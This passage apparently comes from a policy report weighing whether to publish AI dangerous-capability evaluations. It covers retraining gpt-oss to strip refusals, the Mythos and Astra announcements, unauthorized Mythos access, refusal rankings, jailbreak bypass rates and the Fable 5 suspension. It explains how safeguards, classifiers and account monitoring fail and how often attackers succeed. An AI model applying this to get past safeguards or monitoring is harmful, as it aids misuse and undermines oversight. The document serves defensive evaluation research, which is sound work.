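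They retrained one copy for biology and another for hacking, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, on the biology tasks. They also made comparisons with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

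On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained copy beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, its average was similar to o3's and about three to five points above that of DeepSeek R1 with web access. The copy was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. Without the retraining, though, at least one open-weight model that people could already download did as well as gpt-oss or better on most tests.

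Retraining helped even less with hacking. The copy's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. No model broke into any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

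The study could have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss, because its training sets were small and its scaffolding was simpler than some that other researchers had built. OpenAI also didn't retrain the competing models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

OpenAI did not release the retrained copies and described the training only in broad terms. Wallace and colleagues considered whether even this description would help attackers, and concluded that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk because they had shared only "high-level details". They didn't estimate the benefits or the risk, but their results partly support this conclusion. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model web access, and people already knew how to do both. The expensive training for hacking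 achieved almost nothing, so instructions for repeating it would have been of little use to attackers.

Reporting what failed could still save an attacker some time. If only one of four plausible methods works and each takes a week to try, an attacker who tries them in random order needs two and a half weeks on average. A paper that rules out two of the three that fail cuts this to a week and a half. UK AISI has its researchers share negative results internally so that they don't duplicate effort. In OpenAI's case, none of the methods worked well for hacking, which might have persuaded attackers not to try.

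### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI gave outside reviewers more information than it gave the public. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of an earlier retrained model taking the tests (METR, 2025). OpenAI asked METR to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment because the retraining took so many resources.

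METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Four of the six were about elicitation, and three of those four asked for information that gives attackers hardly any help:

- the skills, data and computing power that OpenAI assumed its attacker would have;
- how often the model refused before and after retraining, so that readers could separate refusals from lack of ability;
- how the scores changed when the model had more computing power during the test.

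OpenAI published at least some of each, so a developer can answer several of the most important questions about its elicitation without publishing instructions for repeating it. The fourth recommendation was to train the model on material closer to one of the biology tests, which OpenAI also did.

The review is less reassuring about matters outside its scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether attackers with more resources could go further. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but says it did not change its conclusions. METR also failed to get OpenAI's exact criteria for the High threshold. Those criteria would have helped readers interpret the scores without helping attackers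 raise them.

### Methods that are already easy

In 2026 a team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost", according to an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology. If removing them is that easy, published instructions add little. Some attackers won't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models were already online when OpenAI published its study.

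Saying that something is easy could still prompt people to try it. Suppose 50 people with bad intentions would have tried to remove a model's refusals anyway, and 45 of them would have succeeded. A good recipe that raises the success rate from 90% to 95% would add 2.5 successes on average. But if news of how easy it is doubles the number who try, 45 more would succeed even without the recipe. In this example, almost all of the added harm comes from the announcement, so leaving the method out of the report would hardly reduce it.

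No one knows how many people such news would attract. Articles about uncensored models had appeared long before RAND's finding, and the people who would act on the news are probably more likely than most to have seen them. Developers and governments also need to know how easily the safeguards on open-weight models can be removed, or they may rely on those safeguards.

A published recipe might be more useful to an attacker who wants to remove refusals without damaging the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safety measures sometimes score higher than versions without them, which suggests that crude retraining can reduce ability. Wallace and colleagues avoided most of this loss with only mild adjustments, so this problem may not be a serious obstacle for a skilled attacker.

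### Whether a method works on other models

A published method would help attackers most if it also worked on later models. However, current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI gives no figures for this, but Meta's report is consistent with it. Meta used different settings for each of its four models and wrote separate instructions to get each one to use tools properly.

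The most valuable methods might transfer worst to other models, judging by METR's types of failure. A fix for a spurious failure should work on nearly every task, but METR expects that an attentive person with no special expertise could spot the problem. Fixes for trade-offs take more care and may only work on one kind of task. If the same is true across models, attackers could easily find the methods that transfer on their own, and the methods that are hard to find would soon stop being useful. But METR called its categories informed guesses that it had not yet tested, and a fix that works on many tasks doesn't necessarily work on many models.

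Removing refusals is an exception. Researchers have shown that further training can remove them from open-weight models in general, but this method has been public since 2023.

Good elicitation can give an attacker a large but temporary advantage. AISI cites research finding that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as using five to 20 times more computing power in training. If developers quadruple the computing power used to train their best models every year, a method equivalent to a fivefold increase would give an attacker abilities they would otherwise wait about 14 months for. For a method equivalent to a twentyfold increase, the wait would be about 26 months.

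Publishing even a good method gives attackers a head start only until other researchers would have published it anyway. Ordinary research probably reproduces many of these methods quickly, since companies have strong commercial reasons to make models better at science and programming. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for harmless work in those fields could also make it more dangerous. Companies are less likely to reproduce training data written specifically for a weapons-related test, because few of them have a use for it.

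### Sharing the effort or the method

In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about sharing methods that draw out more dangerous abilities than about sharing tests. But they would still want a developer to warn others if it found that a new system posed a global risk of criminal misuse. Rivals could then prepare for the danger without learning how the developer drew out the system's abilities.

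Eliciting a model's abilities is hard to separate from testing them, however. Asking gpt-oss the biology questions without retraining it was a test, but the score of zero was almost useless for judging what an attacker could do. Song and colleagues themselves list more reliable elicitation as a research priority, partly because people keep discovering unexpected abilities after a model's release. Researchers who followed all of this advice would be improving methods they could not fully share with one another.

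METR wants evaluators to report their effort, but much of what it asks for doesn't reveal a method. Under its 2024 guidelines, evaluators would read every attempt in which the model fell short of the best possible score and describe why it failed. They would also declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat the score. If that team tries seriously and fails, readers have good evidence that the elicitation was thorough, even if neither team publishes a prompt.

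The descriptions of failures are riskier than the declaration, because an attacker could use them as a list of things to fix. OpenAI reported that its model often managed its time badly in hacking tests and gave up too early on promising approaches. Naming these faults seems safe because they are general and every developer is already trying to correct them. Describing exactly where the model went wrong in a pathogen protocol would be riskier.

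Two METR researchers also helped write STREAM, which recommends publishing detailed methods, while the experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about publishing them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* takes the middle position that developers should publish the details or at least demonstrate that their elicitation is good. All of these positions are compatible with publishing the cost, the general approach and a statement from an outside reviewer. The disagreement is over whether to publish full settings, training data and code.

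One reason to publish more than the minimum is to help other evaluators. Wallace and colleagues hoped that their approach would guide other developers of open-weight models, and many of those developers could benefit from it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they recommend, and most met none. A general description may be enough for a large company with its own specialists, but a small one might need the settings or the code to run a comparable test. A developer could share these with the small company privately, as OpenAI did with its reviewers.

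### Measuring how much time a method saves

Researchers could measure how much a published method helps by using a harmless task, such as getting a model to find mistakes in knitting patterns. A team of specialists would first work out how to get the best performance from the model. People who can program but have never done this kind of work would then try to match the specialists' score. One group would see only the score. Other groups would also see the general approach, the full settings or the code. Everyone would have the internet and an AI assistant, as a real attacker would.

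The main result would be the number of hours each person needed. If people who saw only the score took 40 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 20, researchers would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 10 hours. Sixteen people in each group would be enough to detect a saving of 20 hours.

The participants could then repeat the task with a newer model from a different company. If those who had seen the full settings were no faster than the others, the settings would be of little lasting use to attackers. Researchers could also keep a harmless method secret and record how long someone else takes to publish one that works equally well. That delay would show how much of a head start publication gives.

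The knitting task would not show how hard it is to collect hazardous training data, so evaluators should be cautious about applying the results to data collection. But the results could change whether they publish settings and code. If people who saw only the general approach were almost as fast as those who saw the full settings, withholding the settings would barely slow attackers and would make tests harder to check. If only the code saved much time, evaluators could publish the settings and share the code privately.

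## Do capability announcements and model comparisons guide misuse?

Attackers can learn which model to try even from a report that contains no tasks or elicitation methods. For example, a developer might announce that its new model is unusually good at hacking, or an outside group might publish a ranking of models by how often they refuse dangerous requests.

### The Mythos announcement

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

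Anthropic gave Mythos access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic would not release it more widely until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic published technical details only of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, but some of its other claims would still interest amateurs. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. That could lead people who had given up on hacking for lack of skill to reconsider.

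### The unauthorized access

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. The timing makes this look like an attention hazard, since the company had called its model too dangerous to release.

The details make that explanation less likely. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* says that the group already ran a private chat channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models, and used bots to search the code-sharing site GitHub for them. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had login credentials. The group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's names for its other models, with help from data leaked from Mercor, an AI training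 start-up. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group reportedly had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, so it wasn't interested only in the one that Anthropic had called dangerous.

The group may not have needed the announcement to learn that Mythos existed. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that *Fortune* had already reported on the model after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

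The timing is the best evidence that the announcement mattered. Many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks, but the group gained access only on the day Anthropic announced the model. The news may have prompted them to look, or the contractor's systems may not have been able to reach the model until then. The timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic's warning drew the group in, because an ordinary product launch with no mention of danger would also have attracted people who collect unreleased models. Suppose the chance of same-day access was 40% if the warning drew them in, and 30% if they would have gone after any new model. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the first at 57%.

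The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Its source told Bloomberg that the members were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". However, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (Tom's Hardware) reports that they avoided security-related prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them, so their restraint is weaker evidence of good intentions. Either way, the case reveals little about how people who want to cause damage choose a model.

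David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China already had. He may be right, but a contractor's login is little evidence of that, and a government that follows AI closely would want a new Anthropic model whether or not the company advertised it. Lindner's stronger argument is that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. If so, Anthropic could not have kept Mythos secret for long by saying nothing.

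### Warning, marketing and invitation

Many specialists took the announcement as a sincere warning. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restricted release sounded necessary. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's abilities before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The best support for the warning came from Mozilla, which said it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla makes the browser, so it could check whether the flaws were real.

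Others wanted more evidence. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found experts divided on whether the model was a major break or an expected step. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie praised Anthropic for acting responsibly but complained that it had shown the public only a "highlight reel". For example, it had not disclosed how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. That rate would help outsiders judge the warning and probably wouldn't help an attacker much.

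Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". *The Manufactured Mystery of Mythos*, a blog post by the security company SecurityMetrics, argued that the secrecy had made everyone want the model. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public ahead of a large sale of shares, according to news reports collected by Low (2026). This gave some support to the suspicion of a marketing motive.

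In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi replied that leading AI companies play down dangers more often than they exaggerate them, and that the claims about Mythos would not have worked as publicity if outsiders couldn't confirm them. Altman also runs a competitor, OpenAI, which had announced its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, by the time he spoke. A warning can be accurate and also help sell the product. Anthropic's motives affect how far outsiders should trust its warnings, but a claim could attract attackers whether it is accurate or exaggerated.

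The announcement may also have encouraged misuse. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Attackers who read about Mythos couldn't use it, but they could try to find flaws with another model. The security company AISLE found that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*).

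But AISLE had first given those models the sections of code that contained the flaws, and finding the right section among millions of lines is the hard part. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, told Nolan that smaller models might match Mythos only with more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools. The people best able to act on the news were therefore skilled attackers, who had probably already heard that AI could help them. Amateurs had more to learn from the news, but they would have struggled to act on it with the models then available.

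Criminals took advantage of the publicity. BforeAI's *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026) counted 3,188 web domains set up to exploit the Claude and Mythos names in the six weeks after the announcement. Many posed as security scanners or developer tools to steal payment details and login credentials. The publicity did real harm, but the criminals needed only the model's name. BforeAI sells protection against such sites, and its count includes domains that used the Claude name, some of which would probably have appeared without the announcement.

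### OpenAI's statements about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest danger level in its safety framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the model had reached that level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

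A developer can hardly warn people about a model while disclosing less than its danger level. An attacker could take that level as a reason to prefer Astra, but picking the newest model from a leading company would have led to the same choice. OpenAI's statements also lacked the vivid examples that made the Mythos announcement memorable.

The first statement came 27 days before the release, which gave defenders time to fix software and review their systems while attackers had no access to the model. Announcing a danger early therefore favours defenders, unless someone gains access to the model before its release, as the group did with Mythos.

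### Rankings of refusals

Attackers can guess that a new flagship model is capable, but they can't tell from its release date how often it refuses. In July 2026 SecureBio published *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of refusals. It tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. 398 of the prompts ask for information that a model should not give the general public, and the other 144 are harmless biology questions that it should answer. Each model received each prompt ten times, and three other models judged whether the answers contained the requested information.

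The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model) and 96.4% (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous prompts. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%. Sonnet 4.6 was also the most likely to refuse harmless questions. It answered 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%.

SecureBio named every model but shares the full set of prompts only on request, with developers and vetted researchers. It also hid the subject of one group of prompts because most models answered every question in it. Even the four most cautious models did badly on this group, which accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts they failed to refuse. Publishing the subject could have helped attackers using almost any model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators may want to keep a specific field of biology private if the results make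 it sensitive.

SecureBio did not check whether the models' answers were accurate or useful, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model is the best choice for an attacker.

| Model | Share of dangerous questions refused | Share of its answers that are useful | Questions usefully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| B | 30% | 45% | 31.5% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker who read only a developer's announcement that model A was the most capable would choose A, and one who read only a ranking of models by refusals would choose C. The best choice is B, and someone could work that out by combining the ranking with published capability scores, which is an example of the puzzle problem that Lewis and colleagues described.

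In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones that covered both refusals and ability. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also did worse on software and hacking tasks. Both results would give a company reason to avoid DeepSeek, but an attacker would see the high compliance as a reason to use it and the weaker performance as a reason not to.

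### How much searching a ranking saves

Marshall and colleagues worry about "model shopping", in which an attacker who is refused by one model tries another. In their tests, an attacker using DeepSeek-V3.1 would rarely have needed to switch. It answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and combining it with other models raised the total only to 388.

A ranking saves attackers little time when many models will answer harmful questions. If 10 of 20 models will answer a question, someone who tries them in random order needs about two attempts on average to find one. If only one model will answer, the average is 10.5 attempts, so a ranking that identifies that model saves 9.5. Each attempt on a monitored service may also alert the developer. Rankings like SecureBio's therefore help attackers little now, but could help them more as more developers improve their safeguards.

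The results for some of the better-guarded models support the same conclusion. Marshall and colleagues found that four leading closed models together answered about 60% of the dangerous prompts. Adding Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5 increased the number answered by 9.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 added none. Switching models helped more here than it did for someone who started with DeepSeek.

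### Whether a ranking pushes developers to fix a model

SecureBio publishes its rankings partly to give developers an incentive to improve. It tested four of the models in May and again on July 2, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Dangerous prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
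| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

SecureBio published the paper after both tests, so Gemini's rise was not a response to a poor published ranking. Google might have learned of its score privately or changed its safeguards for unrelated reasons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions that Google also updated its safeguards on mental health during this period. Grok and GPT-5.5 got worse, the opposite of what a push to improve would produce.

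The second tests show how quickly developers can change a model that runs on their own servers. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, and none had in May. Gemini still answered almost all of the harmless questions.

Such changes can also make a ranking misleading. In May, Gemini was the most permissive of the four models. An attacker who chose it for that reason in July would have been refused 73.5% of the time, slightly more than the 72.2% average for picking one of the four at random. SecureBio plans a regularly updated ranking, which would be more useful to developers and customers, but also to attackers.

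Whether a ranking does more harm than good depends partly on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose 100 attackers act over a year. Twenty use a permissive model that gives them a 2% chance of success, and 80 use stricter models that give them a 0.5% chance, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.8 a year. A public ranking leads 20 more attackers to switch to the permissive model, which raises the expected number to 1.1 a year. If the developer then makes that model as strict as the others, the expected number falls to 0.5 a year.

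If the fix comes after exactly six months, the total is 0.8, the same as if nobody had published the ranking. Publication is worthwhile if the fix comes sooner and harmful if it comes later. But the example assumes that only a public ranking would get the developer to act. An evaluator who first warned the developer privately might get the fix without directing anyone to the model, and could still publish if the developer did nothing.

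### Models that nobody can recall

The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to poorly guarded models, but it makes an exception for models that are already public, which outside experts could help fix. The exception covers all 52 models in SecureBio's ranking because they were publicly available, although a ranking inevitably draws attention to whichever model comes last.

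The exception makes the most sense for a model hosted on a company's own servers. If the permissive model in the example were open-weight, people would keep their copies, and the yearly rate could stay at 1.1 for as long as the model remained useful. Outside experts could do little to lower it.

Withholding a ranking of open-weight models would not protect people for long either, because attackers can download the models and test whether they answer harmful requests. If attackers would have found the permissive model within a month anyway, the ranking adds one month of risk, or 0.025 successful attacks, compared with 0.3 over a full year. They can also download "uncensored" versions of many stricter open-weight models, so a ranking of the original versions helps them less than it seems to.

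Public criticism could still improve later models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out after the US government's comparison, refused more of SecureBio's dangerous prompts than DeepSeek-V3.1 had, though fewer than 30%. But other developers' models also improved. Google's refused about 9–12% of the prompts in one generation and about 45–54% in the next. DeepSeek's might therefore have improved without the criticism.

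### Data on how attackers choose

Little public evidence shows why attackers pick one model over another. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers on criminal forums who offered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. If buyers mainly wanted the most permissive model, sellers would have little reason to offer Claude, since Anthropic's best models refused the most in SecureBio's tests. Buyers may care more about fame, price or general ability. But a few advertisements are weak evidence, and people who want help with fraud or hacking may choose differently from people who want help with biology.

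Developers have better data in their records of accounts they have flagged or banned. Suppose malicious requests to a model rise from 200 to 300 a week after its developer announces a dangerous ability, while those to a similar model with no such announcement rise from 200 to 260. The announcement might then account for about 40 of the extra requests. Curious journalists and researchers would test the model too, so the developer should separately count the accounts that showed other signs of criminal intent. The count would still miss people who used open-weight models on their own computers.

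Researchers could fill part of that gap by tracking which models criminals discuss and sell before and after each new ranking. Police could add evidence from seized computers, including the order in which a suspect tried models and whether the suspect had read a ranking first. Even a few such cases would show what actual attackers had known.

SecureBio could test how publication affects developers by choosing five of the ten at random, publishing their results immediately, and giving the other five their results privately for six months. If refusal rates typically changed as much as they did between May and July, one round could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 40 percentage points. Several rounds could detect a smaller one.

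If attackers mostly chose models for their fame or price, evaluators could publish rankings with little risk of guiding them. If criminals instead moved to the lowest-ranked models within weeks of publication, evaluators should warn developers first and delay naming any model that its developer could still fix. If developers improved their models as much after a private warning as after public naming, evaluators would have less reason to name those models, except to inform their users.

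## Should the measured failure rates of safeguards be published?

Evaluators can publish a safeguard's bypass rate without publishing the methods that got past it. The methods are more useful to an attacker, and all the publication schemes described earlier let evaluators withhold a working method. Whether to publish the rate is harder to decide, because it helps customers and governments judge a model but may also help attackers decide whether the model is worth attacking.

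### What a bypass rate leaves out

A failure rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts the testers made, how much time and money they spent, how skilled they were and what they counted as a failure. Readers also need to know whether the developer has since fixed the failures.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, published most of this when it tested four leading models in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks, and ran them against each model. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. On xAI's Grok 4.5, random search found 63 and the experts found 385. If FAR.AI counted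 each attack once, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones succeeded against the same safeguards. The combined rate of 30% would overstate an amateur's chance of success and understate an expert's.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models may still have given harmful answers, because an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not have counted as universal. Universal jailbreaks could still exist, too. If one attack in 500 worked, 1,500 independent attacks would still all fail about 5% of the time. A determined attacker might also know unpublished techniques.

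Anthropic disclosed less about its own tests of Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The hours and the list of testers suggest a serious effort, but the statement omitted the number of attempts and the number of narrower failures, so readers could not calculate a bypass rate or compare it with another company's.

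### Repeated attempts

Suppose a safeguard fails 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 attempts, it is more than 99%. Such a safeguard would barely slow down someone who could keep trying for free.

Real attackers often can't keep trying, because developers monitor accounts and ban people. If the developer in this example has a 5% chance of banning the account after each failed attempt, the attacker has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban, no matter how many times they are willing to try. With five accounts, the chance rises to 60%. The difficulty of opening new accounts can therefore matter as much as the bypass rate.

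Attempts can also be related in other ways. If one harmful question in 100 always gets an answer and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is still 1%, but repeating one of those 99 questions never works. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt will do better than the formula predicts.

An attacker may also need more than one harmful answer. If a project needs 20 and monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each one, the attacker has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 without being caught. Anthropic relies partly on this kind of monitoring. It expects some attacks on Fable 5 to succeed, so it keeps customer data for 30 days to help find and stop them. Testing one answer at a time would not measure the benefit of this monitoring.

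The cost of finding a working attack is easier to interpret than a percentage because it reflects the number of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI uses cost as its main measure for comparing models. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on the other two models. Cost figures don't account for account bans unless the testers use ordinary accounts that the developer is free to close.

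### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a bypass rate is only half of what governments need. They want companies to test a version of each model that never refuses, as well as the version with safeguards. The unrestricted version shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed or if someone stole the model. The two results together lead to different decisions:

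| Ability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model |
| Not dangerous | Weak | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Strong | May be safe on the company's servers, if it guards the model against theft |
| Dangerous | Weak | Not safe to release in any form yet |

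They illustrated this with four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, so a reader with only those scores would have thought them equally risky. But in a separate test, GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A reader with only the compliance rates would have wrongly thought o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro equally risky, although Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on the chemistry questions.

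The second test had only 39 requests. If a model complied with five of them, its measured rate would be 13%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 27%. The test could distinguish GPT-4o from the other models but not rank the rest. Rates from direct requests also tend to make a model look safer than it is. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none did as well under attack as in normal use.

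Few companies reported test results both with and without safeguards when Bowen and colleagues looked. OpenAI did so in its system card for o1, which gave figures and described its methods. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but gave no refusal rate and listed no tests of a version without safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a company will want to know whether its safeguards work before it has a model that needs them. This is their answer to a company that could object that one good result is enough, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon doesn't need to refuse. A version that never refuses is also tempting to steal. They think strict limits on access can deal with that, which is plausible for a large company but less so for a small one.

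They don't ask companies to publish everything. Where details are sensitive, a company would give its full methods and results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. The public would learn at least whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, despite its more cautious starting point, would also publish overall risk levels before and after safeguards.

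### Whether a rate attracts attackers

The main argument against publishing failure rates is that people will see a low rate as a challenge to break the safeguard and a high rate as an invitation to misuse the model. Both effects are possible, but they depend on who reads the rates.

Suppose a developer announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, and 1,000 hobbyists take this as a challenge. If each has a 0.5% chance of finding one, five will succeed on average. If each person who succeeds has a 10% chance of posting the method online instead of reporting it, there is a 39% chance that at least one person posts a method.

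Many of these people would have tried anyway, though. Gray Swan (2026), a company that sells AI security testing, has a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers and runs regular contests for them. Such contests can help developers because they give people a reason to report what they find. A low published failure rate may also deter attackers who want help with a crime and don't care about the challenge.

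Publishing a high failure rate can help an attacker even if the bypass method stays secret. If the bypass rate is 3%, an attacker who would give up after 20 failed attempts has a 46% chance of getting through. If they read the rate and decide to make 100 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. Publishing only "under 5%" would probably encourage them nearly as much. Banning attackers would remove much of this gain, so publishing a high rate is most dangerous when the developer does little monitoring.

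Publishing a failure rate for each attack technique is riskier than publishing an average because it shows attackers which techniques to try first. Most readers don't need the separate rates, and the developer, who does, can receive them privately.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a major model went offline partly because of an unpublished finding about a safeguard. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model offered to selected partners with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

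Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to US officials, though about leading AI models in general. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Reports collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* differ on how the two sides reached that point. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes' notice. The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method, but the evidence for this was unclear and Anthropic disputed the claim. The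 safeguard finding therefore contributed to the order but may not have been the only reason for it.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She had seen more of the evidence than most critics, but Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer chosen by both sides.

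The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming work. By the earlier formula, a 1% failure rate would let a persistent attacker through fairly soon, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure also covers only that technique and doesn't measure how the classifier would handle others.

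### Rating how serious a failure is

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. Anthropic makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones, so a user who gets past them may obtain only something harmless. Two models with the same 2% bypass rate could pose very different risks if one gives routine programming help and the other gives complete attacks. After the suspension, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block, so readers can at least see what should count as a failure.

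Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its own draft for comment, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes. The draft scores a jailbreak for hacking from 0 to 3 on each of four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first counts most and limits the effect of the others. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have scored 0 on it.

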